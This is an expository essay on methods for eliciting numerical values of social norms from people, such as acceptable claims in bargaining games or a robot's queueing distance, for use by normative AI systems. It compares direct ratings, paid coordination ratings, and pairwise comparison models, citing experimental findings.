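# Eliciting the values of social norms from humans for normative AI systems

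## What it means to give a social norm a value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines social norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. Many contain a quantity, such as how close one may stand to a stranger, how late one may arrive for dinner, or how large a share of a common sum one may claim. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed several procedures for learning about norms from people, either by asking them questions or by observing them. These procedures are called elicitation. They matter to engineers because an artificial agent that follows such a norm, or enforces it on others, needs a number for the quantity.

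Few people standing in a queue could say in centimetres how far apart they should stand. They don't need to, because someone who steps too close can notice the stranger in front glance round and step back. A delivery robot in the same queue has a motion planner that needs a distance at which to stop. If the engineers don't choose one, the robot's collision margin or training data will determine it. A robot could perhaps learn to react to the glance as well, but someone would still have to set a threshold for how much discomfort is too much.

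### The terms

A norm value is the number that fills in a quantity the norm leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. A number attached to "allowed" is a maximum, one attached to "required" is a minimum, and one attached to "appropriate" is more like a target.

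A moral value is different from the value of a norm. It is an abstract ideal, such as fairness, that a person ranks against other ideals. Researchers who model bargaining also include wealth among these ideals. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral values, which motivate a person from within, from norms, which work from outside through what people expect of one another. The two can conflict, as when an employee stays at the office until eight because everyone else does, but thinks it wrong to live that way.

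Preferences are the rankings themselves, and sometimes their strength. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) represents a preference as a number between −1 and 1, which expresses how far a given person, judging by a given moral value, prefers one state of the world to another. The paper also gives a simple example of a normative system, meaning a set of norms, with their norm values, that an AI system or a society of agents follows or enforces. In a world without taxes, a salary S turns a person's money M into M + S. With a norm that taxes income at a rate t, the result is M + S(1 − t). At the paper's rate of 20%, a salary of 3,000 adds 2,400. Although a tax is a law rather than an informal rule, the example shows why a norm's value matters, because a program that has the norm without t cannot calculate how much money the person has after payday.

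Norms also differ in whether they concern what people do (descriptive norms) or what people ought to do (injunctive norms). *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) drew this distinction and showed how widely the two can differ with an experiment in a hospital car park. The experimenters either cleaned the floor or covered it with rubbish, then left a handbill under each driver's windscreen wiper. In the clean garage, 11% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 41% in the littered one. When a confederate first dropped a handbill in front of the drivers, drawing their attention to the floor, the figures were 6% and 54%. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, cites a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering. Public disapproval of littering was the same throughout the original experiment, so an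 estimate of the norm based on behaviour in the littered garage would have accurately described what people did there but been a poor guide to what people approve of.

Injunctive norms also require distinguishing what a person judges to be appropriate (a first-order belief) from what they think others judge to be appropriate (a second-order belief). Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, argue that the social norm consists of second-order beliefs, since someone who wants approval has to guess what others approve of. Their best illustration is an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with young husbands in Saudi Arabia. Nearly 90% of the men thought it appropriate for women to work outside the home, but a large majority underestimated how many other men agreed. Averaging their private opinions would have suggested a norm in favour of women's employment, even though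 few women in the country had jobs.

Conduct alone can be just as misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had a norm of sharing but hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share. An observer who counted shared meals would have found few and might have wrongly concluded that the Ik had no such norm.

### The ultimatum game

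Much of the research on norms with numbers in them uses a bargaining game that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer claims part of a sum, here 1000, and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) uses only simulated players. Its version of the game has 16 proposers and 16 responders, who stay anonymous, keep their roles and meet a new partner in each of 20 rounds.

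The game suits the subject because its norm has exactly one open quantity, the share that it is normal to claim, and every move by a proposer is a number on the same scale. Norms can also affect how people play. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real people sometimes turn down as much as 40% of the sum. Human data are also plentiful. A meta-study by Cooper and Dutcher pooled six experiments with 5,950 demands and replies; proposers claimed about 562 on average in the first round, and responders accepted about 81% of the time.

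The figure of 562 is descriptive and does not show that people consider 562 the right amount to claim. Part of the restraint may be prudence, because a greedy proposer who expects a rejection also has a reason to ask for less. A norm for splitting a windfall with an anonymous stranger also may not carry over to wages or road space. The game has a more modest use as a simple setting for studying how to measure norms.

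### Three unknowns behind one choice

Suppose a proposer claims 600. Her claim may depend on at least three things. The first is the norm value, which is the claim she thinks is normal among the people she plays with. The second is her own moral values, which determine what she would claim if there were no norm. She would claim near 500 if she ranks fairness high and near 1000 if she ranks wealth high. The third is how much weight she gives the norm relative to her own values. Researchers and engineers easily confuse these because a single observed claim depends on all of them.

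The simplest way to write the mixture is as a weighted average:

claim = w × (own preferred claim) + (1 − w) × (norm value)

Here w is the value weight, the share of the decision that comes from the person's own moral values, and the norm supplies the rest. Now take two proposers who face the same norm value of 500:

0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 500 = 600
0.2 × 1000 + 0.8 × 500 = 600

The top line describes someone who is mildly greedy and moderately respectful of the norm. The bottom line describes someone who would like to take everything but mostly does as others expect. The two make identical claims, and a thousand more rounds under the same norm would not tell them apart. This is called ambiguity, which means that several settings of the unknowns fit the data equally well. The opposite property is identifiability, which means that good enough data leave exactly one setting.

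An observer can tell the two people apart when the norm changes. If the norm value rises to 600, their claims become 650 and 680. In general, the claim changes by (1 − w) times the change in the norm value, so an observer who knows both norm values can solve for w and then for the preferred claim. The preferred claim can't be recovered when w = 0, because the person's own preference then has no effect on her behaviour. The problem is harder if the observer doesn't know the norm value either, because a fair-minded person in a greedy group, with a preferred claim of 500, a norm value of 700 and equal weights, also claims 600.

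Görges and Nosenzo describe the same difficulty outside games, in women's working hours. In their model, a woman chooses her hours of paid work by weighing what her wages buy, her time at home with a child, and the disapproval she meets if she works more than a limit set by a gender norm. That limit is a norm value. Short hours could come from a low limit, but also from low wages or a strong wish to be at home. Shortly before reunification, over 90% of East German women were in the labour force, against at most 60% in West Germany, and people often cite the remaining gap between the regions as proof of different gender norms. Görges and Nosenzo point out that more childcare in the East, or employers more used to mothers as workers, could also produce this gap. The cause matters to a government choosing between nurseries and hiring quotas.

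Different questions reveal different unknowns. Asking the proposer what most others would consider a normal claim reveals the norm value, or her perception of it, without involving her own character. Asking what she personally thinks is right brings in her moral values, though probably mixed with norms she has absorbed. Asking whether she cares more about fairness or wealth yields a ranking, not an amount of money. To learn the weight, a researcher has to see her choose under at least two different norms, or ask what she would do under them, because a single claim doesn't separate the weight from the other unknowns.

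### Latitude, and the return potential model

So far the norm value has been a single point, but groups usually tolerate a range of behaviour around it, called the norm's latitude. Jackson (1963) gave the classic account of latitude in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*. He studied authority among the staff of mental hospitals and called his method the return potential model.

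Jackson gave each respondent a short situation, such as a patient asking his psychiatrist for three days' leave with his wife, and a list of six things the psychiatrist might do, each more authoritative than the last. The respondent rated every act on a 9-point scale from high approval to high disapproval. Jackson then plotted the average rating against the amount of the behaviour. The curve's highest point marks the behaviour the group approves of most. People commonly call that point the norm, but Jackson preferred to use the term for the whole curve. He called the stretch of behaviour where the curve lies above indifference the range of tolerable behaviour, or latitude.

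Which single number is useful to take from the curve depends on its shape. When people have a right to do something, Jackson expected only faint approval up to the limit and a steep drop beyond it. For a duty, he expected strong disapproval of anyone who falls short and perhaps high approval of anyone who does more than the duty requires. The useful norm value for an upper or lower limit is therefore the point where the curve crosses between approval and disapproval, which may be far from the peak. A robot that took the peak of a "right" curve as its limit would enforce a stricter rule than the one people hold.

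Two further measures describe the extent to which a norm exists. Intensity is the curve's average distance from indifference, whether above or below, and shows how much people care. Crystallization measures how much they agree. Jackson thought that a norm clearly exists when both are high, but in some of his hospitals the staff who agreed about authority did not feel strongly about it, and those who felt strongly were in conflict.

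Jackson asked respondents how they themselves would feel about each act, so his curve consists of first-order beliefs. Görges and Nosenzo's argument implies that he should have asked how they thought others would feel. Which question is better depends on how the values will be used. Second-order beliefs show the approval that people expect, so they are the better guide to why people behave as they do. Jackson's curve shows the approval that a person would actually receive, if respondents answered truthfully, so it might suit a machine that has to avoid giving offence.

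Latitude is a property of the group, whereas the investigator chooses the permitted range, which is the span of norm values that a researcher or a program may set or ask about. In the ultimatum game, a method might allow any claim from 0 to 1000, or only claims from 500 to 1000 on the assumption that nobody demands less than half. This choice can affect the measurement of latitude. Jackson tried measuring latitude as the proportion of the behaviour scale that people approve of, and found the result hard to use because it depended on the units and range of the scale. For example, a group that approves of every claim up to 650 approves of 65% of the options on a scale from 0 to 1000 but only 30% on a scale from 500 to 1000, although it is equally strict in both cases.

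### The rival approaches

Researchers have tried five broad ways of getting a norm value. In direct judgement, they ask people what is appropriate, or what others think is appropriate, sometimes paying them for matching the majority's answer, as in the method of the economists Krupka and Weber. In comparison, they show people two or more concrete cases and infer the value from their choices. In inference from behaviour, they estimate the norm, along with the person's weights, from what people do, without asking them anything. In probing, they add chosen questions or situations to the observations, either by searching for cases not yet seen or by asking what someone would have done if a past event had gone the other way. In the last approach, they compute a norm value from a stated goal or have a model predict what people would say, without asking people about the norm.

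## Asking people to state the norm directly

The main argument for direct judgement is that a norm can guide behaviour only if the people who live under it know roughly what it requires, so a researcher can ask them for its value. The answer comes in the units of the question, and the researcher doesn't have to model how people make decisions or separate the norm value from the other influences on a proposer's claim.

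Questions can also cover behaviour that rarely occurs. If everyone in a town gives up their seat to elderly passengers, watching the buses won't show how badly people would think of someone who stayed seated. Görges and Nosenzo use this example to argue that researchers should measure disapproval of each deviation as well as the behaviour people consider ideal, because severe disapproval puts more pressure on a passenger than mild disapproval does. Researchers can also ask about situations that hardly anyone has met, such as a delivery robot joining a queue.

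The argument is weaker when people know a norm but can't put a number on it, as with the distance to keep in that queue. Respondents may also report their own opinion instead of the norm, or adjust their answer to favour themselves. Researchers have developed several question formats to address these problems.

### A single number

The simplest method is to ask people for a number, but the researcher must first decide whether she wants an ideal ("What is the most appropriate claim?") or a limit ("What is the most that a proposer may claim?"). If the question is vaguer, such as "What claim is normal?", some respondents may give an ideal and others a limit, and the average of their answers would measure neither.

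Economists have used a version of the first question. *Measuring norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2024) describes a procedure in which respondents pick the single most appropriate action from a set of options. When the options are amounts of money, the answer is already a norm value, but it doesn't show how quickly approval falls for amounts above or below it. For example, two groups might both choose an equal split, even though one would barely mind a 60–40 split and the other would be outraged by it.

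### Rating every action

A researcher can get the missing information by listing the possible actions and having respondents rate each one, as Jackson did for his return potential curve. Ratings also help people who know a norm but can't put a number on it. Someone who couldn't say how many centimetres to leave in a queue may easily judge that 40 is too close and 150 is fine.

This takes more of the respondents' time. Jackson's hospital staff gave 252 ratings, one for each of six acts in 42 situations, and needed about an hour on average. The options also have to include the quantity the researcher wants to measure. In another of Jackson's studies, at a telephone company, respondents rated workers who "hardly ever" or "almost always" overstayed their lunch break. Their ratings could show how often people tolerate lateness, but not how many minutes of it they tolerate.

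Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* reports ratings that can be used to calculate a norm value. They used the dictator game, which resembles the ultimatum game except that the recipient can't refuse. One person has $10 and decides how many whole dollars to give to an anonymous person who has nothing. A group of 107 people rated each of the eleven possible gifts as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. Another 92 people rated a "bully" version, in which both players start with $5 and the first may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final divisions of the money.

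Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and used the average as the norm value. They paid participants for ratings that matched the most common one. This payment affects whose opinion the ratings reflect, but not how the norm value is calculated.

| Recipient ends up with | Average rating, standard game | Average rating, bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
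| $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $6 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| $7 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| $8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| $9 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In the standard game, the most approved action is to give $5. The smallest gift with a positive average rating is $4. Its average is just above zero, and 68% of respondents gave it one of the two favourable ratings, compared with 30% for a gift of $3. The person deciding can therefore keep $6 and still be approved of on average. On a scale of 1000, the same ratings give a norm value of 500 if the norm is an ideal and 600 if it is a limit.

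A straight line between the ratings for $3 and $4 gives a finer estimate of where disapproval turns into approval:

edge = 3 + 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.14) ≈ 3.53

This would allow a claim of up to $6.47. The straight line is an assumption, since nobody rated amounts between $3 and $4. The spacing of the four scores is a convention, but it makes little difference here because scoring the two "somewhat" ratings at a half instead of a third still puts the edge at $3.53.

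A program that enforced the ideal as a limit would be too strict, as with Jackson's "right" curves. Treating the limit as the ideal would also be a mistake. If a program divided money itself and always kept the $6 that the limit allows, its conduct would receive an average rating of 0.14, compared with 0.87 for an equal split.

In the bully game, an equal split is still the most approved outcome, but leaving the other person with $4 is now rated −0.09, so the lowest approved amount rises to $5, which is also the ideal. The first player reaches the same 6–4 division by taking $1 in the bully game and by giving $4 in the other game, and respondents judged taking more harshly. A researcher who had asked only for the most appropriate division would have got the same answer in both games and missed the change in the lowest approved amount.

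The ratings of very generous gifts show that an average can be hard to interpret. Giving away all $10 received an average rating of 0.18, but 43% of respondents called it very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate, so there may be no shared norm behind the average.

### The two-stage method

A rating may express the respondent's own opinion or her view of what others think. The cheapest way to learn her view of what others think is to ask how most other people would rate each action. Görges and Nosenzo call this the belief survey. In their example, someone waiting for a bus during the pandemic realises that she has left her mask at home. She could board anyway, cover her face with a scarf, or go back for the mask. Respondents say how appropriate most people would find each choice. But predicting what others think takes effort, and a respondent who doesn't try will probably give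 her own opinion. Someone who never wears a mask also has a motive to report that other people don't mind.

*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) studied the difference between what people expect others to do and what they believe others think they ought to do. Researchers now use its two-stage procedure to measure the latter. In the first stage, respondents give their personal opinion, without payment for any particular answer. In the second, either the same people or a new group guess the first-stage answers, and the researcher pays them for accuracy.

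If most people in the first stage name 500 as the right claim, but most people in the second stage guess that the common answer was 600, the researcher has two norm values. The difference between them shows that people are following a greedier norm than they privately endorse. Görges and Nosenzo describe a real case from Britain in 2020. Before the first lockdown, most people approved of keeping their distance and not shaking hands, but believed that most others did not. After the government made the lockdown law, people's beliefs about others came to match their private opinions, which had not changed. A survey of second-order beliefs alone would have recorded a norm against distancing that suddenly reversed, and would not have shown that most people had been in favour from the beginning.

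The procedure also gives the guessers a definite target. The first group answers without knowing that anyone will guess, so its members have no reason to coordinate. But they still aren't paid for their opinions, which may not be honest. Görges and Nosenzo imagine a survey about contraception in which respondents express more liberal views than they hold. If the second group expects this, its members earn most by predicting the insincere answers, and the researcher pays for accurate guesses about a norm that doesn't exist. Aycinena and colleagues tested whether a wish to look good distorts the method in this way. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) describes the evidence from that test as weak.

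### Paying people to agree

Krupka and Weber's method combines the two stages. Respondents read a description of a situation and every action available in it, then rate each action on the four-label scale. They know that the experimenter will pick one situation and one action at random when everyone has finished. Anyone whose rating of that action matches the most common rating in the session receives a bonus. The bonus was $5 at the Pittsburgh sessions and $10 in Michigan, on top of $7 for turning up.

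Respondents can't talk to one another, so each has to guess which rating the others will choose. Any of the four ratings would work if everybody picked it. In such games people tend to settle on an answer that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Krupka and Weber argue that a shared norm provides a focal point. If everybody knows that it is very inappropriate to keep all $10, "very inappropriate" is the obvious rating to choose, even for someone who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping the money.

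The weakness of this argument is that other things can stand out too. Respondents could all choose the leftmost label, for instance. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category because people with no view of the norm could easily have coordinated on the midpoint of the scale, although Fallucchi and colleagues cite a later test that included one and found no distortion. When a norm involves a number, a legal limit is often a competing focal point. Görges and Nosenzo discuss an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which respondents rated driving just below and just above the speed limit. To earn the bonus, respondents could have called every legal speed appropriate and every illegal one inappropriate, regardless of what drivers tolerate. Lane and colleagues found little sign that respondents did this.

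In a more direct test, Fallucchi and Nosenzo attached pictures of different sizes to the labels, including an oversized green smiley on "very socially appropriate". Görges and Nosenzo report that the pictures made almost no difference where a clear norm existed, but that where there was none, respondents chose the label with the conspicuous picture more often. The method is therefore least reliable when the researcher doesn't know whether a norm exists, and she may not be able to detect the problem from the ratings alone.

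In theory, it is also unclear whose beliefs the bonus rewards. A respondent who wants to match the others has to predict their ratings, but the others are predicting ratings too, so her answer may be a belief about what others believe others believe, and so on. These beliefs all agree when everyone knows the norm and knows that the others know it. When people are wrong about one another, as the young Saudi husbands were about women's work, the matching game will return the shared mistake. To find such mistakes, researchers have to ask for private opinions separately.

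### What payment changes

Paying for answers makes a survey more expensive and harder to run, so researchers have checked whether it is worth doing. Fallucchi and colleagues ran three online studies with 5,114 people in Britain. All of the participants tried to match the most common rating, whether or not they could earn money for it.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,105 participants to receive either £1 for each match or nothing. The task took about five minutes and had three possible bonuses, so the top rate was equivalent to £36 an hour. Each participant rated the behaviour in three short stories, each designed to expose a different fault. In one, a doctor ignores a beggar after reading an article that calls this "very socially appropriate", a phrase the researchers included as a rival focal point. In another, a drug company raises a price when demand goes up, which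 tested whether thinking about a bonus would make profit-seeking look better. In the last, a student walks out of a café with a lost wallet. For this story, the researchers reversed the order of the labels without warning, and afterwards asked what time the café clock had shown.

Payment hardly improved the quality of the answers. Paid participants spent 320 seconds on the study, compared with 305 for unpaid participants, but their instructions were 104 words longer, which could explain the whole difference. They remembered the clock slightly more often (50% against 46%), a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer of them dropped out (8, compared with 30 in the unpaid group). The planted phrase had no more influence on paid participants (average rating 0.29) than on unpaid ones (0.28).

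Paid participants rated the drug company's price rise −0.87 on average, and unpaid participants rated it −0.79. Fallucchi and colleagues had registered a test for a shift towards approval, so they count this as no evidence that payment makes people materialistic. But the shift towards disapproval is too large to dismiss easily as chance. This may be because people who expect "very inappropriate" to be the most common rating have more reason to choose it when money is at stake. If so, payment makes a group look somewhat more united than its members' own views would suggest.

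In the second study, 2,512 people first transcribed ten strings of letters and digits, some of them deliberately hard to read. The researchers then showed each person the score of someone who had done a little better or a little worse, and asked how appropriate it would be to give a 50p bonus to the better performer. (Everyone eventually got the bonus.) Without payment for matching, people who would have gained from this rule gave it an average rating of 0.71, and those who would have lost gave it 0.63. With payment, both groups averaged about 0.67.

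The result suggests that payment can remove a self-serving bias, but the researchers collected the paid ratings in a later round rather than assigning payment at random. The gap between unpaid winners and losers also appeared in only one of two rounds. They differed by 0.01 in the first round, with 484 people, and by 0.11 in the second, with 1,020. Even with the bias, both groups approved of the rule on average.

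A self-interest bias of this size could matter more when estimating where approval begins than when estimating what people approve of most. If every rating in the standard dictator game fell by 0.11, the smallest approved gift would rise from $3.53 to about $3.90, while the most approved gift would stay at $5. A researcher might run into this bias when asking shopkeepers who rely on deliveries, and pedestrians who don't, how long a robot may block a pavement.

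The third study, with 1,497 men, tested whether the researcher's gender also biases answers. Participants saw a photograph of either a male or a female researcher, then rated stories about topics such as male breadwinners and sexism at work, on which men and women seem to hold different norms. Their ratings were almost identical whichever photograph they saw. Because there was no bias to correct, the researchers did not run a version that paid a bonus for matching.

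Ratings may also be less sensitive to a respondent's position when respondents are paid only for matching others' ratings. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) collected Krupka-Weber ratings of dictator-game gifts from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties. The ratings did not depend on the respondent's role, even though dictators had an interest in a norm that let them keep more.

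Krupka and Weber originally told respondents to rate what they themselves believed to be appropriate, but paid them for matching everybody else. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested six versions of the task on 1,228 Americans online. Three kept the contradictory wording and reminded people of the bonus once, on every screen, or never. A fourth removed the contradiction by asking what most people think. The last two offered no bonus and asked either for the respondent's own opinion or for what most people would think.

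He ran all six versions twice, the second time with questions that people had to answer correctly before they could start. The ratings were practically the same throughout, except that the clearer wording changed the ratings of gifts of $0 to $3 in the first experiment but not in the second. Fallucchi and colleagues list other comparisons with the same result, including one by Veselý in which 270 students rated behaviour in the ultimatum game.

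König-Kersting warns that the choice of question can still matter. In the dictator game, people's own opinions agree closely with what they think others believe, so a respondent who is asked about one but answers about the other still gives roughly the right answer. He mentions other settings where the two differ. The method's sensitivity also matters less if respondents understand the task, but many did not, which is a problem for any use of their answers to predict behavior.

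Together, these experiments give fairly good reason to pay respondents who stand to gain or lose from the norm, but little reason to pay anyone else. Fallucchi and colleagues give similar advice, and also recommend payment when people rate actions they had the chance to take earlier in the same experiment, since they may want to justify what they did.

### The range of answers on offer

A more general objection to direct judgement is that the options on a questionnaire influence the answers. In 1985, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found that Germans reported watching more television when the answer options covered higher numbers of hours. They proposed that people take the middle of a scale to represent the average person and place themselves accordingly. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already shown that even an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it,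 an effect known as anchoring.

If questions about norms work in the same way, a list of claims from 500 to 1000 would produce a higher norm value than a list from 0 to 1000, so the result would partly depend on the researcher's choice of list. This may be happening in the dictator game, where the equal split gets the highest rating and is also the middle one of the eleven options.

Evidence suggests that the peak, at least, is not a product of the list. Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for versions of the game from other laboratories, including one by List that adds options to take money from the recipient. Adding options at one end shifts the middle of the list, yet respondents still rated equal sharing the most appropriate action in every version examined. König-Kersting's respondents also gave the equal split the highest rating, although they saw one gift at a time in random order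 and so never saw a sorted list with a middle.

Ratings are less reliable for finding where approval ends than for finding the most approved gift. König-Kersting's average ratings lay between −0.10 and 0.56, whereas other experiments with the same game typically range from about −0.80 to 0.90. He doubts that using online respondents explains the difference, since other researchers found the wider range on the same platform. He suspects that showing the gifts separately narrowed the range, but did not test this by showing some people the full list. If he is right, the layout can make an action that people strongly condemn look almost acceptable. The most approved gift would stay the same, but the point where approval ends would be nearly impossible to locate, because even the worst-rated gift was only just below zero.

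Two labels are too few to distinguish mild from strong approval. But with many labels, respondents in a matching game find it harder to coordinate and may fall back on some other focal point, so Krupka and Weber settled on four. Görges and Nosenzo describe a continuous scale, devised by Merguei and colleagues, that avoids this trade-off by paying each respondent according to how many others give a rating close to hers. A finer approval scale still doesn't make the norm value more precise. If the gifts go up in whole dollars, the ratings can only place the edge between two consecutive amounts.

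A researcher can guard against the objection by varying the list. She can give some respondents claims from 0 to 1000 and others claims from 500 to 1000, and check whether approval ends at the same amount. If that amount changes with the list, the ratings don't support a single limit. She can also ask a separate group for a number without offering options.

A defender of direct judgement can also point out that people already know a well-established norm, whereas hours of television are hard to remember. The smiley experiment supports this, since conspicuous pictures influenced people only where no clear norm existed. This helps less when an engineer needs a number for a new situation, such as how close a delivery robot may stand to a stranger. Respondents have had little chance to form a shared view of that, so the distances on the questionnaire may be their best clue.

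## Asking people to compare cases

The best argument for comparison is that people can often compare two acts even when they can't assign a number to a norm. For example, someone might watch one video of a delivery robot stopping at arm's length in a queue, and another of a robot creeping forward until it nearly touches a shopper's bag. She can easily say which is ruder without giving either act a number, or even a label such as "somewhat inappropriate".

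Comparison also avoids differences in how people use a scale. One respondent may reserve "very inappropriate" for outrages while another applies it to anything that annoys her, so their ratings differ even if they would rank the acts the same way. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) adds that a rater's scoring habits may drift over time, and that people find it easier and quicker to choose between two items than to score them.

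### From choices to scores

To turn choices into a scale, researchers usually give each act a score and assume that people choose the act with the higher score most of the time, but not always. In the model that Thurstone published in 1927, a person perceives the difference between two scores with a random error, which follows a normal distribution. Bradley and Terry's model of 1952 uses a slightly different curve and has a simpler formula. If acts A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that someone chooses A is

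P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

The difference between the scores is then the logarithm of the odds:

s(A) − s(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 100 people judge a robot that joins a queue and stops 120 cm, 80 cm or 40 cm behind the last person. Seventy-three find 120 cm more appropriate than 80 cm, while the rest think 120 cm leaves a confusing gap. When the choice is between 80 cm and 40 cm, 88 prefer 80 cm.

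s(120) − s(80) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1
s(80) − s(40) = ln(88/12) ≈ 2

The score for 120 cm is therefore 3 points above the score for 40 cm, and the model predicts that about 95 people in 100 would prefer 120 cm to 40 cm. A researcher can check this by asking people to choose between the two. If only 70 in 100 preferred 120 cm, a single score per act would not describe their answers.

The scores reflect how consistently people choose one act over another, which can differ from how much better they think that act is. Everyone might prefer 40 cm to 35 cm even though the difference hardly matters, and the formula would then make the two acts' scores infinitely far apart. Shah and colleagues rule this out by assuming a known limit on the size of the scores, and their guarantees of accuracy become weaker as that limit grows.

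Comparing cases that differ in only one quantity can be uninformative, because everyone knows which direction is worse. Researchers learn more from cases that differ in two ways, such as a robot that waits silently at 60 cm and one that beeps at 90 cm.

### The missing zero

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, because the formula depends only on differences between scores. Shah and colleagues therefore require the scores to sum to zero, a convention unrelated to approval. All three columns below fit the queue answers equally well.

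| Robot stops at | Lowest score set to 0 | Scores sum to 0 | Score for 80 cm set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cm | 3 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 80 cm | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 40 cm | 0 | −1.67 | −2 |

Comparisons rank acts without showing which ones are permitted, because they can't distinguish a group that finds all three distances acceptable from one that finds all three rude. The positive score for 80 cm and the negative score for 40 cm in the middle column therefore don't show, on their own, that people approve of one and disapprove of the other. If the researcher had also included a robot that rams the shopper's heels, and it had scored 7 points below 40 cm, the same convention would have given 40 cm a score of +0.5, even though nobody had changed their mind about that distance.

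A ranking is enough for some decisions, even without a zero point. For example, a hospital with one kidney and two patients will give the kidney to one of them, so it only needs to know which patient ranks higher. Comparisons can also show how much one consideration counts relative to another. If a dependent child adds 0.5 to a patient's score and each expected year of life adds 0.1, one child counts as much as five years, wherever the zero is. But a robot that has to stop at an acceptable distance needs a zero, because a ranking of distances doesn't show which ones are acceptable.

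One more judgement can set the zero point of the scale. If respondents say that 80 cm is just acceptable, the researcher subtracts its score from all the others, which gives the last column of the table. An act is then permitted if its score is positive and not permitted if its score is negative. This also works for cases that nobody judged directly, such as the robot that beeps at 90 cm, as long as comparisons link them to the 80 cm case.

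If respondents disagree about what is just acceptable, the researcher can ask each of them whether 80 cm is acceptable and treat the answer as a comparison between that act and the limit. If 62 of 100 say yes, the limit lies ln(62/38) ≈ 0.49 points below the score for 80 cm. The scores fall by 2 points between 80 cm and 40 cm, so the limit is about 70 cm if the score changes linearly with distance. The calculation also assumes that people are as consistent when they judge acceptability as when they compare acts.

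The added question requires a direct judgement, so self-interest or the choice of options can distort the answer, and an error in that answer shifts the limit for every case. Because it is only one question, a researcher can ask it carefully, perhaps by giving different groups different example distances.

The comparisons must also connect all the acts, directly or through other acts. If people compare short distances only with other short distances, and long ones only with other long ones, their answers don't determine the difference in value between the two sets. Shah and colleagues show that linking two large sets through a single pair is also a poor design. With d acts and n answers, their bound on the total squared error then grows as d³/n, compared with d²/n when people compare every pair. The bound also grows as d²/n when people compare each act with only a few others in a well-mixed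 pattern, which takes far fewer distinct pairs.

### Comparison against rating

Only experiments can show whether people are more consistent when they compare cases than when they rate them. Yet researchers who use comparisons often treat their reliability as settled. *Comparative Separation* (2026), for example, credits Thurstone's law with establishing that comparisons are more consistent, but the law only models how people make comparisons.

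Shah and colleagues ran seven such experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants. The researchers randomly assigned them either to give a number for every item or to choose the larger item in each pair, then converted the numbers into choices so that they could compare the two methods. In the five tasks with correct answers, an error was a wrongly ordered pair. The advertising taglines and search results had no correct answers, so the researchers counted disagreement between participants as error.

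| Task | Error, comparing | Error, giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
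| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, though part of the time saved may be because each pair required one answer instead of the two required in the other version. The gains were much smaller for taglines and search results than for city distances. The tagline and search tasks are the most like judging a norm, because they call for an opinion and have no correct answer.

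A choice also contains less information than a number, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing five people from each group and estimating the true quantities from their answers. Comparisons gave clearly better estimates of city distances, with a squared error of 0.168, against 0.330 for numerical answers. For spelling mistakes the two methods were about equally accurate (0.358 and 0.350), and for piano notes the difference was small compared with its variation between draws.

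Before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as if they already knew the ends of the scale. This gave the estimates from comparisons a zero and a unit, which comparisons alone can't provide. Someone who needs to know how many miles apart two cities are, or how many centimetres of space a robot must leave, wouldn't know the ends of the scale in advance.

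In theory, the number of items and answers affects both methods in the same way, so the choice between them depends mainly on how noisy each kind of answer is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion, and the only other factor it finds is the spread of the true scores. Shah and colleagues advise researchers to try both methods first on a few questions with known answers. Questions about norms have no answer key, so a researcher would have to check consistency instead, but people can be consistently wrong about what others think.

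The two methods may also measure slightly different things. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analysed six Mechanical Turk experiments of this kind and found that direct choices differed from choices reconstructed from ratings, with stronger evidence of a difference in the more subjective tasks. People who compare two acts may therefore not be silently rating each one and picking the higher.

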